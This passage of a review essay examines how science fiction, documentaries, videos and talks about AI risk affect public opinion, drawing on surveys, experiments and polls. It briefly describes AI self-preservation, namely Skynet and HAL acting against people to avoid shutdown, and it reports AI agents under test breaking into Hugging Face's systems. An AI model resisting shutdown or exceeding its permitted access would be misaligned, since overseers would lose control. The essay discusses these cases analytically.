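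Surveys that compare heavy and light viewers have a milder version of this problem. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Even those people can encounter fictional AI in the news. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, found that nine of 64 American news stories about AI mentioned a fictional AI. ICDS (2018), a defence think tank in Estonia, quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons and wonders whether people would fear such machines if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Surveys can't answer his question because there is no public to survey that has never heard of the films.

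Cultivation theory also depends on viewers seeing a consistent picture, and science fiction does not portray AI consistently. Skynet tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, but the android Data in *Star Trek* is a loyal officer. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked 1,222 Americans which images came to mind when they thought of AI. The most common choice was helpful robots (647 people), followed by killer robots (527). The theory therefore gives a clearer reason to expect viewers to picture AI as a robot than to expect them to fear it.

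### What surveys of viewers find

Fiction is one of the main ways people learn about AI. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in 2019, and 40% said they learned about AI from films or television shows, nearly as many as named social media (45%) or television reports (42%).

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who watch more science fiction think differently about AI. In March 2020 they asked a representative sample of 1,936 Americans what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 13% described it as dangerous or out of control, 9% described it as a benefit, and 11% named a work of science fiction or a character from one. People who watched science fiction more often were more likely to name a work or character, and the odds rose by about a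 third with each step on a four-step scale of viewing frequency. But they were no more likely to describe AI as dangerous.

The survey also measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, paying for research with public money and banning it. Frequent viewers were slightly more supportive, but the difference could be due to chance. Six months later, Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of the respondents again. Viewing did not predict how their support had changed. The estimated difference between the most and least frequent viewers was about 0.06 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.18.

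The average may hide opposite effects in different groups. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted support of 2.89 for frequent viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who rarely watched it. Among frequent viewers, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends or family and 2.65 for those who rarely did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which mostly presented AI as progress in 2020, made the frightening films seem exaggerated, while people dwelt on the most dramatic films in conversation. If news coverage has since become more alarming, it could now have the opposite effect on the same viewers. These patterns deserve little weight, though, because together they explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later support.

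*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research published in English, describes a 2015 survey in which Liang and Lee asked 1,541 Americans how often they watched science fiction and how much they feared autonomous robots and AI. Frequent viewers were more afraid. Pintér calls the association moderate, and it remained after controls for demographic differences. This finding and the survey on support for AI can both be right, since a person may fear AI and still want scientists to develop it.

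Some science-fiction viewers seem to hold stronger opinions both for and against AI. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans in December 2022 about AI image generators. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art, but also more likely to believe that these programs take artists' jobs and steal their styles. An interest in technology could explain both results, because people who think about a subject often have more to say for and against it.

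### Believing what the films show

Nader and colleagues asked people where they got their information about AI and whether entertainment media portrayed it realistically, but did not measure how much science fiction they watched. People who got information from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. Opinions about realism were more closely connected with beliefs about AI, as the table shows. Its percentages come from the published counts and leave out people who took no side on the realism question.

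| Belief | Find portrayals of AI realistic | Find them unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI (among those with a view) | 83% | 64% |
| Could feel affection for an AI (among those with a view) | 42% | 15% |

People who found the films realistic were more optimistic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that believing science fiction makes people dread AI. They were also less likely to mention jobs and surveillance, but this is not clear evidence of a finite pool of worry, because respondents were asked what AI can do, not what worried them.

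Nader and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005 for the difference on takeover, but a standard test on the four counts behind the first row gives about 0.19, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The reported value probably comes from a test that also included the people who took no side on realism, few of whom thought a takeover possible.

### Why the surveys cannot settle the cause

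Liang and Lee surveyed people only once, so their results cannot show whether the films caused the fear. Their demographic controls would not remove the influence of, say, an interest in technology.

Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same people twice, which helps to establish whether viewing or beliefs came first. But this design is poorly suited to testing cultivation theory, which holds that viewing shapes beliefs gradually over years. If twenty years of films had already shaped someone's view of AI, the first survey would reflect that influence, and adjusting for the first answer would remove it. The second survey could then detect only what another six months had added. The lack of a clear difference between heavy and light viewers in the first survey is therefore better evidence against a large effect, although light viewers know the films too and may also have been influenced by them.

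The measure of viewing is also crude. Brewer and colleagues asked about science fiction in general, so someone who watches *Star Trek* every evening counts as more exposed than someone who has seen every *Terminator* film and little else. A 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by Young and Carpenter, reported by Pintér, suggests that the difference matters. Viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. However, people choose which series they watch, and those who dislike weapons may already prefer one kind to the other.

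Countries have different fictional traditions, but comparing them doesn't easily show how fiction affects beliefs about AI, because they also differ in their economies, politics and experience with robots, and Hollywood films reach all of them. Pintér describes a study of newspaper coverage of the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Chinese papers were less likely than American ones to present the program as a threat, which the researchers attributed partly to China's lack of a tradition of apocalyptic AI stories. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 30% of Americans expressed worry when asked how AI made them feel, compared with 14% of South Koreans.

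Among studies published up to 2025, Pintér found few experiments that directly measured science fiction's effect on attitudes to AI, and no long-term studies of viewers. In a 2024 study, Kumar and Rukmini showed films to 128 engineering students and gave them an article about humans and robots. Afterwards, nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic, but the researchers had not asked them beforehand, so the films may not have changed their views.

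### Frightening pictures and killer robots

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within the same March 2020 survey. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group instead read that AI could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

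People were also randomly assigned to one of four picture conditions. Some saw virtual assistants (an Amazon speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri), some saw friendly-looking robots that real companies make, and some saw film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the machine that attacks humanity in an *Avengers* film). The rest saw no pictures. Combined with the four texts, this made 16 groups.

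The pictures alone had no detectable effect on support for AI, while the texts had a small one. People who read only the warning averaged 2.41 out of 4 and people who read only the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59 (d = 0.17), but neither group differed reliably from people who read no extra sentence.

The combination of text and pictures mattered more. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning and saw the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw the virtual assistants. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people were unsure what to conclude from the pictures unless they also read a text with a similar meaning. The gap of 0.48 points exaggerates the effect because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between the highest and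 lowest.

Seeing two still pictures is much less exposure than watching a film, and the experiment again measured support for AI rather than concern. It is still useful because all readers saw the same warning, but only some saw it beside a picture of a Terminator, which is close to how newspapers illustrate articles about AI risk.

Obozintsev's experiment contained no science fiction, so it is less informative than its title suggests. In March 2018, 176 students read one of four versions of a newspaper article about software that recognises people's emotions. The versions covered the software's benefits, its dangers to privacy, both or neither. Students who read about both had stronger positive feelings, but this was the only significant result from 36 tests, and about two would be expected by chance.

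When Obozintsev asked the students what they thought of when they heard about AI, most described a threat to humanity, whichever article they had read. Many mentioned robots, and some named *The Terminator*. Obozintsev suggests that these associations may be so ingrained that one article cannot shift them, as cultivation theory would predict. Alternatively, an article about mood-reading software may have been too mild to change anyone's mind.

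Young and Carpenter's survey also included an experiment about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots" to attract public attention to a complex issue, according to an account on Good Authority, a political science site. The researchers varied how they described the weapons and whether they first reminded people of science fiction. According to Pintér, neither change had a significant effect overall. People who watched a lot of science fiction were much more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had been reminded of it first.

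The researchers controlled the reminder of the films, but not how much people had watched. The result therefore gives some support to the idea that films influence opinion mainly when people are reminded of them, and only among people who know them well. It may not extend to opinions about extinction, because a killer robot on a battlefield looks much more like a Terminator than a computer in a research laboratory does.

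Carpenter, writing separately on the political science blog The Duck of Minerva, reports that support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question mentioned "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". Carpenter concludes that people find the weapons themselves frightening, and that campaigners are responding to an existing fear rather than creating one. But that fear could itself come from films, which a change in the question's wording cannot test.

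### Is the danger like *The Terminator*?

People who warn about AI disagree over whether to accept the comparison with *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper rejected it on a 2021 podcast, saying that stories in which robots come to hate humanity and arrive with guns had damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture such a plot will find the whole subject ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn of extinction from AI, complained in a 2018 interview about journalists who illustrate every article on the topic with a Terminator. Yudkowsky objected that nobody serious expects machines to become spontaneously malicious.

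The pseudonymous writer skluug, who quotes both of them in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the comparison is broadly accurate. The case for worrying about AI is that people may build systems more powerful than themselves, and that those systems may not share their goals. *The Terminator* contains both ideas. Skynet attacks in the first film because it sees all people as a threat, and in the second because its operators try to shut it down, not because it hates anyone.

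On this point skluug reads the films more accurately than their critics do. The idea is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence. Even without malice, a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Similarly, HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills because the astronauts' plan to disconnect it endangers the mission.

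The comparison with *The Terminator* fits less well in other respects. skluug concedes that the time travel is absurd and that the war is too even. A system far more intelligent than people would probably not lose to resistance fighters, so skluug describes the real danger as worse than the one in the film. A film about a sudden war also doesn't show viewers the gradual loss of control that some researchers expect instead.

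skluug's other argument is about how audiences react. If a campaigner says that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners may think they have misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something. The essay also points to asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies existential risk, says that the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* made a splash just as asteroid tracking was gaining political support. But astronomers had recently watched a comet hit Jupiter, which could account for the support without the films, and Ord doubts that other risks could repeat the success.

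The political scientist Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, thinks the comparison with science fiction is hard to avoid. People judge an unfamiliar danger by the examples that come most easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. No new technology has ever ended the world, so both experts and the public turn to fiction for examples. If Drezner is right, some listeners will think of *The Terminator* even if a campaigner never mentions it.

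The surveys offer some evidence on whether the films mislead people about how a catastrophe would happen. When Nader and colleagues asked for one word to describe AI, 37% of people thought of a robot or android, which gives some support to the complaint about robots. But films may not be the cause, because Brewer and colleagues found that frequent viewers were no more likely than others to answer with general technological terms, of which "robot" was the most common.

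The evidence gives less support to the complaint about malice. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 228 people said that AI could take over the world, but only 87 said that it could feel emotion. Even if all 87 were among the 228, more than 60% of those who thought a takeover possible did not say that AI could feel emotion, so they probably were not imagining a machine that hates. The public may understand Skynet better than Yudkowsky and Piper fear. None of these studies measured whether people expect humanity to win, the error that could contribute most to complacency.

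### Dismissal by association

Piper worries that people will reject a sound warning because it resembles a story they consider silly. There are examples of this. Drezner's essay answers a question from the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided people concerned with AI safety into those with addressable worries about biased content and those "who saw Terminator too many times". The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger, whose work Pintér summarises, describes a related habit, the "sci-fi alibi", in which scientists blame science fiction for public fears about a new technology and so avoid having to answer those fears.

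Ordinary people may be less easily misled by fiction than either side assumes. Hughes and Kitzinger listened to 20 British focus groups discuss genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. According to Pintér, participants often mentioned science fiction, but many did so ironically or critically, as a quick way to express a view they already held. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* describes similar findings about genetics, where audiences used fictional examples while knowing they were fictional. A person who jokes about Skynet may therefore be worried about AI, dismissive of the worry, or just using a familiar word.

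None of these studies directly tested dismissal by association, in which people take a warning about AI less seriously when it comes with a reference to fiction. Nader and colleagues did measure one condition for it, which is that people find the fiction unrealistic. In 2020, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, 49% of their respondents called the portrayal of AI in the *Terminator* films unrealistic and 35% called it realistic. Nader and colleagues also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups at the University of Texas, where only one participant thought a doomsday scenario realistic. That participant expected a system that is brilliant in one way and stupid in another to destroy the world by accident while optimising some product, which is quite unlike the film.

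At least one person, then, could find the film unrealistic but still think the danger was real. The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues gives a better indication of how common this is. Among people who read only the warning, those who also saw a picture of a Terminator had an average support for AI of 2.22, against about 2.5 for the rest. If the picture had made the warning look silly, their support should have been higher than the others', not lower. The picture seems to have strengthened the warning, or at least not discredited it. Carpenter's comparison of labels and the greater opposition to autonomous weapons among *Terminator* viewers also give no sign that people dismissed the danger.

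This evidence counts only moderately against Piper's view, because the picture appeared beside a single sentence rather than an argument, and people can oppose AI without believing that it could cause extinction. A proper test would give everyone the same explanation of how an AI system could resist shutdown. One group would also read that the scenario resembles *The Terminator*, another that it is nothing like *The Terminator*, and a third would read neither. Researchers could then ask participants how believable they found the explanation, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and why they thought a machine might attack. The second group would test skluug's claim that denying the resemblance confuses people, which has no more evidence behind it than Piper's view.

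Science fiction may affect the public and specialists differently. Green is a technical expert, and experts may have more reason to look down on an argument that sounds like a film. But in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a post about debates over autonomous weapons, Carpenter observed that people in the field used silly science-fiction references to defuse arguments that might have turned ugly, and so kept talking to opponents who saw the stakes very differently.

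## Audiences of real films, videos, talks and books about AI risk

Most of the science fiction in those surveys was made to entertain, and any warning in it is incidental. Since 2022, campaigners, journalists and film-makers have also produced much material intended to warn people about AI. Researchers have tested some news items and one talk on real audiences, but there is little evidence besides view counts for the most-watched films and videos.

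### Early tests of articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, ran the first tests and published them in 2023. In December 2022, it showed ten news articles and videos about AI risk to 500 residents of the US and the Netherlands, with 50 people assigned to each item, and asked them the same questions before and after.

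The Observatory used two indicators. For the first, people ranked three events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century. It counted someone as more aware if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. For the second, people estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction in the same period.

On the first indicator, an average of 40% of people became more aware, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. That range is too wide to be chance, so some items worked better than others. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. A CNN video featuring Stephen Hawking did especially well. Readers of the results disagreed over whether this was due to Hawking's fame or the smooth delivery of another speaker, James Barrat, and a test of one clip on 50 people cannot settle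 it.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and added a question about concern, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | People who became more aware | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
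| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | not stated | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |

Concern and the estimated chance of extinction did not rise in proportion. The Fox News video raised the estimated chance about twice as much as the second *Time* article, but raised concern only about half as much. The two Fox News items offer the closest comparison of formats because they share an outlet. The video raised the estimated chance more than the other item did, but raised concern slightly less, so the advantage of video in the first round may not be general.

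The Observatory concludes that trusted outlets have more effect. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and one reader pointed out that its users lean heavily towards the Democrats. Regular Fox News viewers might respond to it differently. With 50 people per item, the gap between 52% and 30% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

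The first indicator probably exaggerates the effect of every item. Someone who has just read about AI and extinction will naturally put AI on a list of things that could cause extinction, whether or not the article convinced them. The scoring also treats a fall as "no effect", so random changes in people's answers can only increase the number of successes. The average estimate is more trustworthy because falls cancel out rises, though the tests had no comparison group.

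The Observatory did not follow up with participants in either round. It cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it did not test this for AI.

None of this evidence compares entertainment with a sober warning. Wilson's pilot study comes a little closer, because one of its four short texts was a story about people gradually losing control to AI. Readers of the story reported the largest increase in concern, and readers of an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals reported the smallest. But with about 25 people per text, the differences could easily be due to chance. Wilson also asked people only afterwards how much the text had changed their minds, which is a poor substitute for measuring their concern before and after they read it.

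### A talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

At the Harvard event in March 2026, Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI would cause human extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The event was not entertainment, though the title is dramatic and the book contains a fictional scenario.

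People estimated the probability of catastrophe by choosing from seven bands. The median answer rose by one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% if the midpoints are used. The average rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Kestin and Soares found that the effect depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
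|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers began with estimates similar to everyone else's, so they did not simply have more room to rise. They also became much more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. These results agree with experiments in which messages most affected people who knew little about a subject. Nine of the 15 newcomers raised their estimates, but with so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths, and up to a fifth might lower theirs. Only two of the experts changed their answers at all.

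The lack of a comparison group matters less because the change was so immediate, as with the cinema surveys about *The Day After Tomorrow*. Still, surveying a second group before and after an ordinary lecture on AI would have helped to separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of social pressure or of taking the survey twice.

Self-selection is the bigger problem. People whom the title would have annoyed mostly didn't attend, so the study had little chance of detecting a backlash. Another 40 people answered the questions before the talk but not afterwards. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

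The survey also did not measure how worried people were or what they did next. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but people can agree with that statement without doing anything about it.

### Films

In *The AI Doc*, director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks AI executives, researchers and critics what kind of world his child will live in. The film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. It took $1,271,825 in two weeks (The Numbers, *The AI Doc*, 2026). If tickets cost about $12, around 106,000 people saw it. The trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by April, more than 50 times that number, so most people who came across the film in its first weeks saw only the trailer.

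Streaming has since made the film much easier to see. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), a September announcement from a nonprofit whose founders appear in the film, says that hundreds of millions of people can now watch it, though this figure doesn't show how many have done so.

Roher told an interviewer in October, "I'm really scared". In the same interview, summarised in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), the nonprofit's co-founder Tristan Harris said he thinks the race between companies and countries will change once they are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to a rival. His theory is about the people running the race, and a cinema audience can affect them only through politics or public pressure.

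Center for Humane Technology, a backer of the film, has a web page for viewers called *The AI Doc*, which offers a discussion guide, a list of seven principles for AI and a movement to join. This is more than *The Day After Tomorrow* gave its audience. The number of viewers who have joined does not appear to be public. Even a large number would be hard to interpret, because the principles also cover jobs, privacy and chatbots that imitate people, so someone could join without believing that AI might cause extinction.

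Netflix released a more sensational film, *AI Gone Wild*, on 12 October 2026. It reconstructs a July cyberattack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pozirekides (2026) explains in *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* that the film-makers used AI to give the agents different voices and wanted to capture the emotional language in the agents’ messages.

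Viewers can doubt the accuracy of a film about a real incident, though it should be harder to dismiss than a story about Skynet. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, appears in *AI Gone Wild* and has since complained that it distorted the attack and that its makers wanted to scare people, according to Benchmark.pl's *Szef Hugging Face krytykuje dokument Netflixa* (2026). Roniger's frightening article lost some of its effect because readers found it less credible, and criticism from the victim of the attack could weaken this film's effect in the same way. There seems to be no audience research on either film.

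### *AI 2027* and its videos

The American vice-president, JD Vance, claims to have read the scenario *AI 2027*, according to 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025). As with Reagan and *WarGames*, this does not show that the scenario changed any policy.

Far more people have come across *AI 2027* on YouTube. 80,000 Hours expected its video about the scenario to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but it had 8.9 million by December 2025, and 80,000 Hours later reported that the total had passed 10 million. The story itself probably accounts for some of the video's popularity, since a BBC World Service video about *AI 2027* was also unusually popular, and another YouTuber's video about it did eight times as well as her average.

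In a review of its first two videos, 80,000 Hours gives more detail than most video makers do:

| Measure, to December 2025 | *AI 2027* video |
|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 |

The average view lasted between nine and ten minutes, much longer than the three minutes Wilson's readers spent on a text. But unless people skipped ahead, at most 29% of views included the ending, where the scenario offers a choice between racing and slowing down. Many viewers may therefore have seen the danger grow without seeing how people could avoid it. 80,000 Hours lists the ending's emotional weight among the reasons for the video's success, though most viewers probably never reached it.

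About 97% of the people who rated the video liked it. Some commenters called it speculation and fear-mongering, or argued that language models only predict text and could never become superintelligent. Comments come from people with strong reactions, so we can't use them to estimate how many viewers discounted the warning.

80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who watches its videos and whether they change what viewers do. A reader who works on animal welfare pointed out that campaigners in that field have made many documentaries without clear evidence that these are a cost-effective way to help animals. 80,000 Hours also wanted viewers to act but was not sure what to ask of them. For its third video, an adaptation of the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it added clearer next steps and a new web page to help viewers find them.

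### Sponsored creators and what their viewers do

Campaigners also pay established creators to cover AI. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen of them for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output concerned AI's effects on society. One had previously made videos about romance novels. The Future of Life Institute says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on creators' content about AI.

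Sponsoring a video is attractive because viewers already trust the presenter, which may matter if the Observatory is right about trusted outlets. But presenters do not always share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, whose channel SciShow made an episode for ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Some sponsored videos avoid the most extreme forecasts and discuss how fast AI is improving or how current systems misbehave, so the view counts for sponsored videos include people who did not see a warning about extinction.

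A few campaigns have counted the actions their viewers took. The YouTube channel Siliconversations asked viewers to email their political representatives, and about 2,000 emails followed from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. The *AI 2027* video would have matched that total with one email for every 4,450 views. However, ControlAI told another video maker that Siliconversations had prompted many more emails than ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations, a much larger channel. A clear request to loyal viewers may produce more action than a big audience does.

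*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which persuaded only five to ten members of Parliament to sign its statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. ControlAI won most of its parliamentary supporters by briefing them directly.

### Combining reach and effect

A message's total effect on an audience depends on three numbers:

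lasting effect = people reached × average change per person × share of the change that lasts

The figures below are invented for illustration. They compare a popular video that barely changes each viewer's concern with a talk that greatly changes the concern of its small audience. Concern is scored from 0 to 100.

| | Popular, weak video | Small, strong talk |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000,000 | 2,000 |
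| Average rise in concern | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| Share that lasts | 20% | 50% |
| Lasting effect (people × points) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The video has 100 times the total effect of the talk, although the talk's lasting effect on each person is 50 times as large. The talk would need an audience of 200,000 to match the video.

If the video instead lowered concern by 0.5 points, the total would be a loss of 1,000,000, and an ordinary experiment could not tell the two cases apart. If scores have a standard deviation of 25, half a point is an effect size of 0.02, and a researcher would need about 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The 63-country climate trial had about 5,000 in each. So a campaigner who relies on enormous reach to make up for a tiny effect may be unable in practice to check that the effect is not harmful.

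Adding up points also treats a tiny change in millions of people as equal to a large change in a few. That may be reasonable for an opinion poll, but it probably isn't for recruiting activists, because someone whose concern rises from 40 to 40.1 will do nothing new.

Nobody has measured all three numbers for the same AI film or video: how many people it reached, how much it changed each person, and how long the change lasted. View counts measure reach only roughly, because one person can view a video several times. The best estimates of change per person come from the Observatory, but its participants had agreed to take part in a study. Multiplying their response by the view count of a video that most viewers don't finish would give far too high a total. Nobody knows how long the change lasts.

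*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch, September 2025) ranks AI safety channels using judgement rather than measured changes in viewers. It multiplies the minutes people watched by scores for how important the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how far the ranker agrees with that message. Good channels produced 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement.

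The comments on *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* show how easily the ranking can change. When one creator corrected the viewing time and costs for his short videos, his result rose from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch defended the original cost figure because it counted unpaid work. They also disagreed about the quality scores, and viewing data can't settle that disagreement.

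### Do warnings advertise the technology?

Some critics think that warnings of doom help AI companies by making their products seem extraordinarily powerful. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the communication professor Serazio (2026) argues that these warnings work as advertising at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic need to justify enormous investments. He reasons that "if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He accepts that the danger may be real and that the people warning of it may be sincere.

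For this to work on an audience, a warning must first make AI seem more capable, and that impression must then make people keener to use, buy or invest in it. The evidence on the first step is mixed. Hoes and Gilardi's doom headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing harm. But the alarming articles in the study of human-like language hardly changed views on whether AI could replace human experts, an ability closer to what customers would pay for.

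The little evidence on the second step points the other way. Those articles made people think worse of AI, and Roniger's increased support for regulation. None of these researchers tested the objection directly by asking whether people wanted to buy a chatbot subscription or shares in an AI company. Investors may also respond differently from the public. Serazio himself has studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, so companies seem to prefer reassurance when they advertise to ordinary customers.

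A related worry is that stories about all-powerful AI will make people want their own country to build it first. However, the articles and videos in the Observatory's first study did not increase support for military involvement in developing AI.

The objection is stronger against *The AI Doc*, which interviews the heads of AI companies, than against ControlAI, which has nothing to sell, or Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices. Kokotajlo denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he sees a real risk that many campaigners are too close to the companies to propose measures that would hurt them. If he is right, a film could frighten its audience and then promote weaker measures than the danger would justify.

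## Opinion surveys: concern, priority and action

American national polls show a rise in concern about AI, mainly among liberals. Some rise would be expected if films and videos had made millions of people more worried, but the polls provide little evidence of what caused it. The reported level of concern also depends heavily on how pollsters word the question.

### How wording changes the answer

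The polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". About 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all.

This question mixes how concerned people are with how likely they think extinction is. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely could answer "not at all concerned" for that reason, or "very concerned" because it would be so terrible. The question also sets no time limit. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, partly replicated YouGov's poll that month with 2,444 American adults and asked separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50.

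More people report concern when a survey describes the danger more mildly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In the same month, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about that outcome. The figure for liberals was still 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure for all Americans. Wording probably explains much of the gap, since something could potentially threaten human survival without ending it.

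Questions about likelihood are hard to interpret without a comparison. In another YouGov survey from 2023, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 70% thought the same of nuclear weapons, 67% of a world war and 25% of an alien invasion. Since a quarter of respondents gave that answer about aliens, many must have taken "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "possible".

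News reports sometimes describe people's estimates of risk as fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. That week, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll on the same subject. A person can see a moderate risk without being terrified, or even thinking about it much.

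Fewer people name AI as a threat when they have to choose between dangers. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. When YouGov asked Britons a similar question in 2016, only 5% picked robots or AI. YouGov (2023) later reported a sudden ten-point increase after ChatGPT's release and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

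Few people mention AI when they have to name an issue themselves. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July survey by the Pew Research Center that asked registered voters which "one issue" they would "most like to hear the candidates" for Congress talk about. The economy came first with 29%, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

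| What people had to do | Who and when | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | American voters, July 2023 | 70% agreed |
| Say how concerned they are that AI could potentially threaten survival | Americans, September 2026 | 73% concerned |
| Say how concerned they are that AI will end the human race | Americans, April 2023 | 46% concerned |
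| Say how likely AI is to wipe out humanity | Americans, 2023 | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Choose up to three likely causes of extinction | Britons, 2016 | 5% chose AI |
| Name one issue for candidates to discuss | American voters, July 2026 | Under 4% named AI |

These polls come from different years and countries, so wording does not explain every difference in the table. The last question is also unusually demanding, because people can care about a subject and still not name it first. For example, only 4% of voters named foreign policy, even though the United States had recently been at war with Iran.

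### Wide concern, low priority

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, but that people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

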